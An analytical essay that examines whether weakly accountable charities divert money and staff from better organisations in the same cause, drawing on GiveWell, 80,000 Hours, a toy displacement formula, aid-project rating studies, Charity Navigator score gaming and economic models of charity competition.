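# Whether poorly accountable organisations crowd out better organisations working on the same cause

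## The argument and the terms it needs

Charities that work on the same problem often draw on the same donors, skilled staff and public attention. Some donors conclude that a gift to a poorly run charity can be worse than wasted, because it helps the charity grow and take up money and people that a better organisation would have used. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early statement of this worry in *Small, unproven charities*, a May 2009 post on GiveWell's blog. The worst case he could imagine for a start-up charity was that it "succeeds financially but not programmatically". In that case, the donor helps the charity gather loyal supporters who never ask for results, and it runs for years or decades without making a difference or finding out whether it makes one. Meanwhile, it absorbs donations and staff that another charity could have used to save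 lives. In 2010 a donor quoted the passage on LessWrong, a web forum, as a reason for doubt about funding the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI.

Karnofsky thought this outcome very common, and he told donors to expect it of any new, untested charity unless they had strong reasons to think otherwise. He thought so because many charities go for years without appearing to investigate their impact. This is fair evidence that charities do not check their results, weaker evidence that they achieve nothing, and no evidence of where their money and staff would otherwise have gone. The post gives no solid numbers, and one reader commented to ask for them in place of speculation.

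Such a charity can last because one person pays and another receives the service. A bakery with bad bread loses its customers because the people who pay also eat the bread. A donor in Toronto who pays for a clinic in Zambia never uses it, and the patients who do have no payment to withdraw. Karnofsky compared the donor with someone who invests in a new business. The investor learns of a failure by losing the stake, whereas the donor gives up the money at the start whatever happens, so failure and success look the same to the donor. He called the result a disaster with "no true analogue in the for-profit world".

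That last claim is probably too strong. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann based his well-known theory of nonprofits on a closely related problem, which he called contract failure. When buyers cannot judge what they are getting, they have reason to prefer an organisation whose managers may not keep the surplus. He treated donors and paying customers alike, as people who hand over money and expect something for it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) objects that university rankings and similar sources have narrowed the information gap in Hansmann's main examples, and that dental practices are mostly for-profit even though patients can judge little of what they get. The dental practices count against Karnofsky too, since they show that a firm can survive on customers who cannot assess it. Rankings help a remote donor less than they help a student, who also sees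 the university first-hand.

Nonprofit status also does not guarantee that an organisation is honest or effective. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than firms. A rule against paying out profits removes only one motive for cheating, and even an honest manager can run a useless programme for many years.

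Accountability here means having to report what one does and achieves to someone who can check it and penalise failure. An organisation is weakly accountable if its income does not depend on anyone checking its results, though it may still do excellent work. Karnofsky's warning conflates weak accountability with poor results, and much of the difficulty in assessing the argument comes from having to separate them.

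### The four premises

The argument that a weakly accountable organisation damages its cause has four steps. A cause here means a problem that several organisations try to solve, such as malaria.

- Growth: gifts enlarge the organisation whatever its results.
- Rivalry: its growth takes resources from others in the cause, or deters them from starting.
- Superiority: those others would have used the resources better.
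- Size: the loss exceeds the good the organisation does.

The growth premise depends on weak accountability. A gift today pays for fundraisers, events and a mailing list, which bring in further gifts. If later donors looked at results, a bad charity's growth would stall. Karnofsky's advice addresses this step. He accepted that a donor might back an unproven charity, provided that the donor knew the field and the place, had studied how similar projects fared, and had good reason to trust the people in charge. The donor should also be confident that the charity was measuring its impact and would close if the project failed. He saw no need for a charity to reach the scale that comes with donations from many casual givers until it had shown results.

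The rivalry premise covers two processes. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, treats them separately. It uses "resource diversion" to mean that a person hired by one organisation is not working for another, and that the same goes for a donation. It uses "crowding out" only for deterrence, in which a group announces that it will work on a problem and others stay away because they think someone has it in hand. The guide gives 80,000 Hours itself as an example. By saying that it would research how to do the most good with a career, it delayed anyone else in the effective altruism community (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good) from starting a similar project. The guide also mentions people who decided against founding a local group because one already existed, and the existing group then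 went quiet.

For this argument, crowding-out has to include both processes: one organisation's growth leaves others in the same cause with fewer resources, or stops them from ever starting. The organisation already in place is the incumbent, and the one that is starting or might start is the entrant. Deterrence is much the harder process to document, because an entrant that never started has no accounts or former staff. The 80,000 Hours example is an incumbent's candid guess about its own effect, and the guide does not name a project that would otherwise have existed.

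According to 80,000 Hours, diversion is a larger risk when an organisation is unusually good at selling itself, when it exaggerates its impact, when donors and job-seekers cannot tell which projects are best, and when the money and people it attracts would have done good work anyway. The last condition matters a great deal because two charities that look equally wasteful can have opposite effects on their cause if one recruits donors who already give to that cause and the other recruits people who had never given to anything.

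It can be hard to show that one organisation is better than another, even when it is easy to assume so. International development has a benchmark, since readers of 80,000 Hours who work in that field often compare a project with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households and could use much more money. Where success is hard to measure, the comparison is with an organisation whose merits are equally hard to measure, or with one that does not yet exist. Someone who says that nobody can tell whether the existing organisation achieves anything therefore has little basis for saying that a rival would achieve more.

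Karnofsky's version is also awkward because he warned about start-ups, and used the warning to defend a preference for larger charities with track records. The crowding-out argument is often about an established group that keeps out a better newcomer, and donors who insist on a track record make it harder for newcomers to raise money. Geri Stengel, a consultant who commented on the post, objected that every nonprofit was once a start-up and that someone had to take an educated risk on it. Karnofsky agreed, and replied that GiveWell wrote for casual donors, who are badly placed to take that risk. This is reasonable as advice, but it leaves new charities dependent on informed donors, meaning those who investigate how good a charity is before they give.

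People leave out the size premise more often than any other. A weakly accountable organisation usually does some good, and anyone who says the cause has suffered must first subtract that good from the loss.

The premises hold better for some causes than for others. 80,000 Hours considers global health relatively safe for new projects because the field is enormous, its reputation is established, and success is often measurable. It thinks the risk of accidentally setting a field back is greater in work on human extinction, and perhaps greatest in policy on transformative AI, where success is hard to measure and people still dispute whether the problem is legitimate.

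### Harm compared with what

All four premises concern a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the gift or the organisation. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a first-year medical student who comes upon an injured pedestrian, says he knows first aid and takes charge, so a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance doesn't. The student's bandaging may do some good and still leave the patient worse off than if the student had walked past. However, the guide adds that the ambulance nobody called is free to go to a more serious case. Similarly, the cause loses when a weak organisation takes money from a better one, but a full accounting would also include what the better organisation's disappointed fundraisers and applicants did next.

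Donors who argue this way may be drawing any of three conclusions, and they do not always notice when they switch between them.

The mildest claim is that the gift does less good than another gift would have done. This requires only that a better use of the money exists. A donor writing as multifoliaterose made this claim in *transparency and accountability* (2010), arguing that it was better to save for a future organisation with higher standards than to give to the Singularity Institute immediately. The savings would go into a donor-advised fund, an account where a donor irrevocably puts money now for charities to receive later.

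The much stronger conclusion that the gift leaves the cause worse off than no gift at all needs all four premises. One person who replied to multifoliaterose distinguished the two claims. He pointed out that if a gift to an organisation really does set back its cause, the donor would do better to burn the cash, and naming another charity that deserves the money more adds nothing to the case.

The last conclusion is that the organisation should not exist. Judging this means comparing a world with the whole organisation to a world without it. The effect of one more dollar is a poor guide, because the first part of a budget may pay for the organisation's best work and the latest addition for its worst. Karnofsky made this distinction in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He thought that withholding money was likely better for the institute's mission than donating, but also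 that the case for its having some funding was stronger than the case for its having as much as it then had.

GiveWell had been similarly cautious about charities in general. In the post "Why we prefer the carrot to the stick", GiveWell argued that it could not persuade enough donors at once to cut off funding to the charities that fail to measure their impact, and that there were too many such charities for this to be desirable anyway. It preferred to reward the few that did measure their impact, hoping they would eventually outcompete the rest. That hope is in slight tension with the growth premise. If charities that can show results can win donors from those that cannot, then results affect income to some extent, and a weak organisation's growth has a limit.

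### The argument in numbers

A small formula helps show how the premises depend on one another. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that a donor gives 1 dollar to a weak group, and that the gift enables the group to raise a further g dollars later on. The weak group does an amount of good a with each dollar, so the good it does with all this money is a(1 + g). Some of the later income would otherwise have gone to a better group in the same cause, which does b with each dollar. The fraction of the later income of which this is true is the displacement share, s. The better group therefore goes without s·g dollars, and the cause loses s·g·b. Assume that the rest of the later income costs the cause nothing, because the people who gave it would have spent it on something else entirely. The net effect on the cause is then

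a(1 + g) − s·g·b

Suppose the better group does four times as much good per dollar as the weak one (a = 1, b = 4), and each dollar given to the weak group brings it two more (g = 2). The net effect of that first dollar is 3 − 8s, where s is the share of the later income that would otherwise have gone to the better group. The gift helps the cause only if s is below 0.375. For example, the net effect is 1.4 if s is 0.2, and −1.8 if s is 0.6.

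When g is 0, the second term vanishes and the net effect is a. The gift then does the cause a little good, and the only loss is that the donor passed up a better use of the dollar, which would have done 4 units of good at the better group instead of 1. A donor who believes that a weak charity will not grow on the gift can still call it a poor choice, but not one that sets the cause back.

More generally, the gift does harm when s exceeds (a/b) × (1 + g)/g. The table gives this threshold for a few values, with a = 1.

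| Later income per dollar given (g) | Better group twice as good (b = 2) | Four times as good (b = 4) | Ten times as good (b = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no harm at any s | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 1 | no harm at any s | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

However large g becomes, the threshold never falls below a/b. Even a weak charity that grows without limit must take more than a quarter of its later income from a group four times as good before it damages the cause, or more than half if the group is only twice as good. So harm is plausible where organisations differ widely in quality and compete for the same donors, and much less plausible where they differ modestly.

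Karnofsky imagined, as a worst case, a charity that makes no difference at all. In that special case a is 0, and any displacement does harm, so it matters a great deal whether "weakly accountable" means "useless" or only "unchecked". But if the weak group raises four further dollars, all from people who would never have given to the cause, the gift does 5 units of good. The better group would have done 4 with the same gift, assuming it raised nothing further. Even the mild conclusion that another gift would have been better can therefore be wrong if the weak group is good enough at finding new money.

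The formula counts only money, though a scarce researcher may be harder to replace than a grant. A deterred entrant might have raised funds that the incumbent never receives, which would make the true loss larger than s·g·b. The formula also counts no loss when the money would otherwise have gone to an equally mediocre group, although the cause still loses something. But the better group might have run short of good uses for extra money, in which case b falls as its budget rises and the loss is smaller than the formula suggests.

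### The older meaning of crowding-out

Economists who study charity have long used "crowding-out" in a different sense, to mean the tendency of government grants to reduce private giving. Suppose a city gives a homeless shelter 100,000 dollars, and the shelter's private donors respond by giving 40,000 dollars less than they otherwise would have. Crowding-out is then 40 per cent, and the shelter is still 60,000 dollars better off. The displacement is between funders of a single charity and need not involve a second charity.

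The argument about weakly accountable organisations is that one charity displaces another, whether the money comes from a government or from private donors. Measuring how much a grant crowds out private giving is therefore a poor guide to this displacement. Suppose a shelter receives a grant and its donors stop giving it 40,000 dollars. They might keep the money, or they might give it to another shelter across town. If they give it to the other shelter, the grant has crowded out private giving at the first shelter, but a rival in the same cause has gained.

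## What accountability is, and whether accountable organisations do better work

Organisations answer to very different people for very different things, and even strict supervision may do little for results. Yet donors who cannot see what a charity achieves often judge its work by how open and well supervised it is. The superiority premise tends to rest on this inference, with donors assuming that the group that loses the money would have done more good because it is the more accountable one.

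### To whom, for what, and with what penalty

A charity may have to answer to its donors, the people it serves, a regulator, other specialists in its field, or its own staff. These groups see different parts of the work and have different ways of penalising failure.

| Who checks | What they can check most easily | What they can do about a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Annual reports and accounts | Stop giving |
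| Beneficiaries | Whether the service arrived and was any use | Complain or stay away |
| Regulators | Whether the charity filed its accounts | Withdraw tax privileges |
| Peers | Methods and reasoning | Criticise, or refuse to work with the group |
| Staff | Whether the reports match the work | Speak out or resign |

The people who know most about a charity's work often have the least power to penalise it, as with the patients of the Zambian clinic. A large donor abroad can close the charity with one decision, but may know only what is in its annual report.

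It also matters whether a charity has to show that its books are honest, that it did what it promised, or that its work made a difference. The law mostly concerns the books. *Navigating the Notches* (Mayo, 2021), an economic study of charity ratings, reports that most American charities with receipts above 50,000 dollars must file a yearly return called Form 990, and that a charity that fails to file for three years in a row loses its tax exemption. This is a serious penalty, but a charity can avoid it by filing, even if its programme helps nobody.

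Accountability is different from transparency, low overheads and good governance, though people often conflate them. A charity that hands out bed nets against malaria might publish its full accounts, spend 4 per cent of its income on administration, and have an independent board and a policy on conflicts of interest. It would then be transparent, have low overheads and be well governed on paper. But if it sent all its nets to a highland district with almost no malaria, it would be ineffective, and it would be weakly accountable as long as its donors never asked about malaria cases. If a funder started counting cases and threatened to leave, the charity would become accountable for its results, but it would remain ineffective until it moved the nets.

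Low overheads are probably the most common substitute for judging results, because anyone can calculate overheads from a tax return. In 2013 Charity Navigator, the most widely used rating site in the United States, signed a letter urging donors to look beyond overheads. Nonprofit experts still complained to The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the site gave higher marks to groups with low fundraising and administrative costs.

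### Four hard cases

A charity can pass an audit and still run a programme that fails. PlayPumps, a South African invention, were children's roundabouts that pumped water from a borehole as they turned. They won a World Bank award and the backing of celebrities and a bottled-water brand. Giving What We Can's *Do many charities fail to help people?* (2022) recounts that the pumps often broke down and gave water only while someone kept pushing. Communities told aid organisations that they preferred their old hand pumps. A critical 2007 UNICEF report noted that the $14,000 spent on each unit would have paid for several ordinary boreholes with hand pumps.

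An auditor could have confirmed every purchase and installation without discovering any of this. The users knew, but they had no control over the money. The programme also continued after the criticism. Its international fundraising body disbanded in 2010, but the original South African charity was still installing the pumps in schools in 2022.

A research group that publishes little poses the opposite problem. Suppose a small team of mathematicians holds no open meetings, issues no annual report, and every few years releases a proof that changes its field. Its donors cannot follow the work, but other mathematicians can check each proof, and the team would lose its reputation if the proofs were wrong. The team is opaque about its activities but accountable to its peers for its results. If it never released the proofs, it could still be excellent, but an outsider could not tell it from a team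 that had achieved nothing, and a donor would have to rely on knowing the people. A rival that produces better annual reports is not necessarily doing better mathematics.

A single large donor may supervise an organisation very strictly. Whether this helps depends on what the donor wants and understands. The political scientist Dan Honig (2019) describes a public-sector version of this situation in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*. The American aid agency USAID depended on a suspicious Congress, which by one estimate had specified in advance how the agency should use almost three quarters of its budget. USAID monitored its projects with about 200 standard indicators, recently cut from 500. One person who had worked for several of its contractors spoke of pressure to "document more than do".

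A private charity with one patron can end up in the same position. It may also do much better, because a patron who knows the field and asks about results can be a stricter judge than 100,000 casual donors. But nobody corrects the patron, so if the patron's priorities differ from what the cause needs, the organisation will probably follow the patron.

New groups have no results to report yet, so a donor who asks for them learns only that the group is new. At the time of Mayo's study, Charity Navigator rated only charities with at least seven years of tax filings and at least 1 million dollars of revenue in two consecutive years, so a missing rating was no evidence of a charity's quality. A young group can still be accountable for its plans. It can say in advance what it will do by a given date and what would count as failure, and a funder can pay in instalments. The funder can then learn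 whether the group is honest and competent before learning whether its idea works.

### Why checking might improve the work, and what it costs

The best reason to expect accountable groups to do better is that people are often wrong about their own work and have motives not to find out. GiveWell's *Transparency, measurement, humility*, a blog post from 2007, argues that openness invites other people to correct mistakes and that measurement allows mistakes to be corrected by checking the facts. Someone who doesn't measure results because they are too busy helping people must be very sure that the help works. The post treats this certainty as arrogance, and says the same of large foundations that keep their reasoning confidential.

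GiveWell's experience partly supports the argument. In a later post, GiveWell reported that the organisations it wrote about often corrected it on key points when it discussed drafts with them. It counted much of the time it spent on public write-ups as time spent checking its thinking. Few if any readers checked most of its claims, but any reader could pick one that looked doubtful and follow it to the source. This light form of accountability works only if GiveWell would lose credibility when a claim failed such a check.

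In the same post, GiveWell is much more sympathetic to secretive foundations than it was in the 2007 one. It had found that many of its pages took weeks or months to go from draft to publication. Its write-ups could damage the organisations it funded, which might lead good ones to stay away. Even the most straightforward grants involved guesswork that was hard to defend in public. One funder had told GiveWell that they kept their reasoning private because it fell short of academic standards and readers would not find it credible. GiveWell still thought its own transparency was worth these drawbacks, but it no longer found other funders' secrecy puzzling.

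For charities that deliver services, the main cost of accountability is evaluation. A reader of the 2007 post recalled that the California Wellness Foundation had once required its grantees to set aside 10 per cent of their budgets for it. The remaining 90 per cent then has to do about 11 per cent more good per dollar to break even. If evaluation has a one-in-eight chance of revealing a change that doubles the charity's effectiveness, it just about breaks even in a single year, and its benefits are several times its cost if the improvement lasts. This example uses invented odds and assumes that the evaluation can detect the difference and that the charity will act on it. Another reader, who worked in social services, doubted that evaluation could detect the difference. Her organisation's only sign of success was often a few clients who came back years later to say that their lives had improved.

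Accountability can also lead a group to choose worse projects. A group that has to show a result every year has reason to avoid work that will probably fail but would be very valuable if it succeeded. This may matter little for a health charity, since distributing a proven treatment is useful and unlikely to fail, but a research group may lose its best projects.

### Evidence from aid projects

Foreign aid offers unusually good data on these questions because aid agencies rate their completed projects. *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?*, by Honig, Lall and Parks, uses ratings of about 20,000 projects that 12 agencies financed in 183 countries between 1956 and 2016. Agency staff or independent evaluators scored each project on whether it met its objectives and used resources efficiently. The researchers put the scores on a scale from 1 to 6.

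Over this period, agencies adopted policies that gave the public a right to request information. Some of these policies let people appeal a failed request to a body outside the agency's control. The researchers compared the change in ratings after an agency adopted a policy with the change over the same years at agencies that had not. Information policies in general came with an average gain of 0.02 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Policies with an independent appeal came with a gain of 0.29 points, enough to lift a middling project above almost 60 per cent of the others.

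Honig and colleagues think appeals work mainly by making staff careful in advance. In 2011 an activist in Bartın, Turkey, asked the World Bank for information about a disaster recovery project. The bank refused, and she lost both her appeals because the information was not in its records. Her request still alarmed staff in the bank's Ankara office, who spent a lot of time translating and scanning documents, and it made them pay closer attention to their own rules. The gains from appeals were larger where citizens and the press were freer to put pressure on the authorities, and smaller where the country already controlled corruption well.

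This is fairly strong support for the narrow claim that disclosure helps when someone independent can enforce it. The main weakness is that the agencies produced the ratings, and might have marked themselves more generously under pressure. The result held when the researchers used a separate measure of success for World Bank projects, and when they kept only projects from periods when the agency had an independent evaluation unit. However, the study follows public agencies over time rather than comparing an accountable charity with an unaccountable one, and recipient governments carry out most of the projects.

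Honig's earlier study suggests the opposite. He examined how the results of over 9,000 projects changed as countries became less predictable, measured by an index of state fragility. Every agency did worse in fragile countries, but those under tight political control did much worse. Between a country like Armenia and one like Nigeria, their results fell by over half a point on a six-point scale, compared with about 0.06 points for the most autonomous agencies. Honig argues that tight control leads field staff to pursue whatever headquarters can count, and stops them from acting on local knowledge that they cannot prove. For example, if a minister is about to lose his job, a good field officer will start building ties with the civil servants who will outlast him, but no indicator measures this work.

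Honig's data show only that close control harms performance more in unstable places than in stable ones. They cannot show which agencies did better overall, because a project rated 4 by one agency might be rated 3 by another. He also had few agencies to compare.

The two findings are compatible. An outsider with a right of appeal can demand an explanation but does not control what staff do each day, whereas a list of targets determines their daily work. Accountability that exposes bad decisions afterwards may therefore improve results in the same countries where targets worsen results. A donor who learns only that an organisation "reports to its funders" does not know which kind of accountability it faces.

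Other reviews found no simple relationship. *Does Transparency Improve Governance?* looked at schemes in developing countries that gave citizens information about public services so that they could demand better ones. Some schemes worked very well and others appeared to have little effect. *Transparency and performance*, an evidence review on aid, called for a thorough analysis of what transparency initiatives achieve.

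Research on charity ratings does not fill this gap. The earlier studies that Mayo reviews are about how donors respond to ratings, and hers is about how charities respond. None of these studies is about whether programmes work, and the tax returns behind the ratings could not show whether they do.

### How charities respond to a score

Mayo's study does show how organisations respond when someone scores them on particular things. Charity Navigator gave each charity a score out of 100 and converted it into stars, with four stars for 90 or above and three for 80 to 90. From 2011, half of the score came from financial measures, such as the shares of spending that went on programmes, administration and fundraising, and the other half from "accountability and transparency". Neither half measured results. For accountability and transparency, every charity started with 100 points and lost some for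 each of 17 criteria it failed to meet, such as having an independent board or listing the board's members on its website.

Mayo collected the scores of all rated charities from 2002 to 2019, about 9,000 a year by the end. If charities ignored the stars, there should be no sudden jump in their number at 90 points, the threshold for four stars. She found 6,697 scores between 89 and 90, and 7,644 between 90 and 91, counting each charity once per year. To measure the response, she fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the threshold and compared it with the actual numbers close by. Charities near the threshold scored about 2 points higher than they would have without it. They had a reason to aim for an extra star, since it tends to bring in donations.

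To gain those 2 points through administration alone, a charity would have had to halve its administrative spending. This comparison illustrates the size of the response; Mayo did not observe charities making such a cut. Most of her direct estimates for administrative spending were too imprecise to show a change. The exception was 2018, when charities seem to have reduced administration's share of their budgets by 0.6 percentage points, against an average share of 10.6 per cent.

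Some of the improvement was only in the reported figures. Wages are hard to misstate, so Mayo compared each charity's ratio of wages to reported programme spending with the ratio she expected from similar unrated charities. About 19 per cent of rated charities fell suspiciously far below the expected ratio, when she would have predicted fewer than 16 per cent. This suggests that some had relabelled other costs as programme costs. She also recalculated the scores of charities whose reported totals did not match the sum of their own figures. Some of them lost their fourth star, and such errors explained at least 2 per cent of the crowding just above the line.

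Mayo concluded that misreporting was not widespread, and some of it may have been legitimate. For example, a literacy charity that sends a letter both to recruit volunteer tutors and to ask for money has some freedom to decide how much of the postage counts as fundraising. In the version of the study published in 2025, Mayo again puts the response at the equivalent of halving administration, and attributes it partly to misreporting.

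Charities clustered just above 90 on the financial half of the score but not on the half named after accountability, where many scored 89. Those charities could have recovered some of the missing 11 points by adopting the policies that Charity Navigator recommended, but they did not. So the charities worked hardest on the figures in their accounts, and there is no sign that the rating made them more answerable to anyone.

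Charity Navigator has since begun to score impact as well. This is closer to what a donor wants to know, but in *Charity Navigator Stars Can Boost Donations but Charities Might Game the System*, Mayo warns that scoring impact may push charities towards activities that are easy to measure. The Chronicle of Philanthropy opinion piece *Charity Navigator's Ratings Are Inherently Flawed. Here's a Simple Solution* (2024) argues that the new ratings still miss too much of what nonprofits do.

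### How much charities differ

The superiority premise could matter a great deal where the best charities are far better than the rest, even if accountability predicted results only weakly. In the earlier formula, the better group's advantage is the ratio b/a, the good it does with a dollar divided by the good the weak group does with a dollar.

Happier Lives Institute's *The best charities to donate to* (2025) estimates that its top five charities produce, on average, about 1,000 times as much happiness per dollar as a typical charity in a high-income country such as the United Kingdom. The institute calls this figure its best guess. It also reports that donors it surveyed thought the best charities were only about three times better than average.

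*Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness* asked about a narrower group: how much more cost-effective the best charities helping the world's poorest people are than an average one.

| Who answered | Number of people | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Americans recruited online | 168 | 1.5 times |
| People on the Oxford University campus | 200 | 2 times |
| Members of the effective altruism community | 861 | 50 times |
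| Specialists in global poverty | 45 | 100 times |

The specialists worked in areas such as health economics, development and charity evaluation, and three quarters of them gave an answer of 14 or more. The gap between them and the public would be hard to dismiss, but these are opinions, and the specialists' answers did not vary with how expert they considered themselves. The researchers recruited 78 people, but 33 dropped out or said they were not experts. The researchers also told the specialists that the question might be underspecified and asked them to interpret it as best they could.

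The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of ratio. Suppose, as before, that each dollar given to the weak group brings in two more later. If the better group is 1.5 times as good, the gift does no net harm even if all the later income would otherwise have gone to the better group. If the better group is 14 times as good, the gift does net harm once more than about 11 per cent of the later income would otherwise have gone to it, and if it is 100 times as good, the threshold is 1.5 per cent.

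But the survey compares the best charities with the average, and a donor who stops supporting a weak charity may well move to an average one. The right figure for b is the effectiveness of the group that would have received the money. The largest ratios may also come from organisations that hardly compete. In work on blindness, one often-used comparison is between an operation for trachoma, an eye infection, which costs less than 50 dollars, and training a guide dog, which costs 50,000 dollars. That is a thousandfold difference within one broadly defined cause, but someone who gives to a guide dog charity at home might never have considered eye surgery abroad, in which case the displacement share is close to zero.

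Ratios from global health are a poor guide to research and advocacy. Health charities differ partly for reasons a donor can learn in advance, such as how common a disease is and what a treatment costs, and their results can be compared in deaths or years of illness. Research has no such common unit, and its results may take decades to appear. Suppose ten groups each have a one in ten chance of solving the same problem. If one succeeds, it will look far better than the other nine, but a donor who chose beforehand had no reason to prefer it, so for that donor b/a was 1. In advocacy, when several groups campaign for a law and it passes, nobody can say how much each contributed. Some campaigns also set their cause back, and a ratio means little when one of its terms can be negative.

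Research groups may still differ in effectiveness as much as health charities do, or more. But they do not yet have track records that would show a donor the difference, and a better annual report is weak evidence that one group is a hundred times more effective than another. A donor who can justify only a twofold advantage also needs evidence that the displacement share is high.

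## Why donors may keep funding a weak organisation

The growth premise, that gifts enlarge an organisation whatever its results, combines two claims. The first is that a weak charity can keep its donors because they don't notice poor results or don't act on them. The second is that this year's gifts help it raise more in later years. Economists have several explanations for the first and some data on how few donors check results. They say much less about whether a weak charity goes on to grow.

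### Competing for the donors who check

*Information, Competition, and the Quality of Charities* (Krasteva and Yildirim, 2015) explains poor quality without assuming that some founders are worse than others. In their model, many identical charities could raise money for the same cause. A charity that enters pays a fixed cost to build a website, hire staff and register with the tax authorities. Before raising any money, it also decides how much to spend on quality, which includes planning, training and evaluation. Some donors then inspect the charities and give to the best one. The others pick one at random.

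The contest for informed donors is what economists call an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the highest bidder wins. A charity that trains its staff well but comes second gets nothing from the informed donors and cannot recover what it spent. A charity therefore does best either to spend enough on quality to have a real chance of coming first, or to spend nothing on it and live on gifts from people who don't check. Krasteva and Yildirim call a charity that spends nothing on quality a scam. New charities keep entering until these unchecked gifts only just cover the cost of setting up.

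In the model, each charity leaves its quality partly to chance, because a rival could beat a predictable charity by spending slightly more. The odds can be calculated. Suppose the least a charity can sensibly spend on quality is 1 million dollars, and informed donors would give 2 million to a charity of that quality if it were the best. They would give more for higher quality, up to a limit of 4 million. A charity that spends the minimum wins only when all its rivals are worthless, so it breaks even if that happens half the time. The probability settles at one half because more charities would pay for quality if it were higher, and fewer would if it were lower.

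Each charity is worthless half the time if there is one rival. With nine rivals, all nine must be worthless at once half the time, so each must be worthless 93 per cent of the time. The table applies the model's formula to this example.

| Charities in the cause | Chance that a given charity is worthless | Average number of good charities | Chance that all are worthless | Average spending on quality by the best charity (millions of dollars) |
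|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.8 | 42% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 93% | 0.7 | 46% | 1.4 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.7 | 49% | 1.3 |

Here, bad charities reduce the average number of good ones, because a charity with many rivals has less reason to pay for a contest it will probably lose.

The published version of *Information, competition, and the quality of charities* (Krasteva and Yildirim, 2016) reports that the share of scams approaches one as the number of charities grows. The 2015 draft does not state this, but its formula implies it. The chance that a charity is worthless is (m/I)^(1/(n−1)), where n is the number of charities, I is the number of informed donors, and m is the smallest number of informed donors who could make quality worth paying for. As n grows, the exponent approaches zero and the chance approaches one. In the draft, Krasteva and Yildirim instead emphasise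 that the best charity's expected quality falls towards a level above zero, and that even in the most crowded cause there is some chance that every charity is a scam.

This result depends mainly on the assumption that one charity wins all the informed money. If careful donors spread their gifts over the three or four best charities, a charity that came third would still receive some of that money, and fewer charities would give up on quality. Krasteva and Yildirim show that the odds stay the same if a charity also values the quality of its work, as long as it needs money left over to run a programme at all. But the worthless charities disappear if a little quality costs almost nothing compared with the gifts it attracts.

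More informed donors would also help, but in the example, a cause with ten charities would need 256 times as many to bring the worthless share back down to half. The model also predicts that too few donors will be informed, because a donor who checks charities bears the whole burden of checking, while every other donor benefits from the reason it gives charities to improve.

The model only partly supports the growth premise. It explains how worthless charities survive, but in the model they never grow, because the random gifts they receive only just cover their set-up costs. These charities are more like the many appeals that appear after a natural disaster than an established group that dominates its cause.

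### Founders who want to do the good themselves

Sincere people can also found weak charities. Scharf (2013), in *Impure Prosocial Motivation in Charity Provision*, studies founders who care about the cause but get extra satisfaction, or "warm glow", from doing the work themselves. She mentions St John Cymru Wales, which aims to become "the first choice for first aid throughout Wales", as an example of a charity that favours its own output. Such a founder may start a charity even when someone else has a better method and could help more people with the same donation.

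In Scharf's model, charities differ only in how likely their work is to succeed, which founders know about their own charities but donors don't. Each founder decides whether to enter, and a donor picks one of the entrants at random. The donor gives to the same charity again if its work succeeds and otherwise picks another at random. If founders didn't care who did the work, all but the most effective charity would stay out. The more founders value doing the work themselves, the worse the charities that enter.

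Scharf gives no numerical examples, but we can calculate some from her equations. The last column of the table shows what would happen if donors never learned of a failure and so never switched.

| How much more founders value their own work | Lowest chance of success among entrants | Average chance of success | Lowest chance if donors never see failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 84% | 92% | 83% |
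| 50% more | 51% | 76% | 50% |
| Twice as much | 35% | 68% | 33% |

Scharf correctly concludes that donors who leave after a failure improve the selection of charities, but in her two-period model the improvement is small. The threat of losing the second gift deters hardly anyone from entering. Switching also improves the use of the second gift only slightly. When founders value their own work 50 per cent more, the second gift succeeds about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the first. One failure is weak evidence about a charity, and the donor has to choose the replacement blindly. Donors who could watch a charity for ten years would probably do much better.

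Selection would also improve if charities could compete on price. A firm with a better product can undercut a worse one and keep the profit, but a charity has no price to cut for its donors. Scharf argues that private donors have an advantage over governments because they can stop giving on suspicion alone. A government agency may have to prove that a charity failed before it can stop funding it, and American federal rules give grant recipients a right to hearings and appeals. She accepts that the advantage reverses if the government is much better at monitoring the work, as it might be when the charity operates abroad.

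In this model, weak charities start easily but lose donors when they fail. The model therefore counts against the growth premise wherever donors can see the failure. The premise is more plausible in a case like the Zambian clinic, where the donor in Toronto never learns of the failure.

### The cost of asking

Competition can also waste money when every charity does equally good work. *Charitable Giving and "Excessive" Fundraising* (Rose-Ackerman, 1982) models charities that find donors by mailing brochures. Each charity keeps mailing until another brochure would bring in no more than it cost. New charities enter if they expect to raise more than they spend on mailing, without considering the gifts they take from other charities.

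Suppose the residents of a town will give 100,000 dollars in total, divided equally among the charities that write to them, and each charity's mailing costs 5,000 dollars. With four charities, 80,000 dollars is left for charitable work. A sixteenth charity would raise 6,250 dollars and keep 1,250 after paying for its letters, so it enters. But its mailing reduces the total left for charitable work by 5,000 dollars. With 20 charities, they spend the whole 100,000 dollars on letters.

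Rose-Ackerman compares this to a congested road, where each driver considers only their own delay. Early entry does less harm in her model than in the town, because a new charity may suit some donors better and persuade them to give more in total. But if anyone can start a charity and there are always people willing to, entry continues well past the point where it helps, and the share of income spent on fundraising approaches 100%. Competition can push that share high even when donors dislike charities with large fundraising costs.

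The assumption of free entry matters most. A town that allowed only four appeals, or combined them in one annual campaign, would avoid most of the waste. In the late 1970s, the New Haven branch of United Way, which runs joint appeals for many charities, reported spending only 5.3 per cent of campaign money on fundraising. Public funding may also change how hard charities compete. *Strategic interaction in the market for charitable donations* (Hagen, 2024) finds that when a government both tops up donations and pays charities a lump sum, the effect of the top-up depends on whether the lump sum exceeds their fixed costs.

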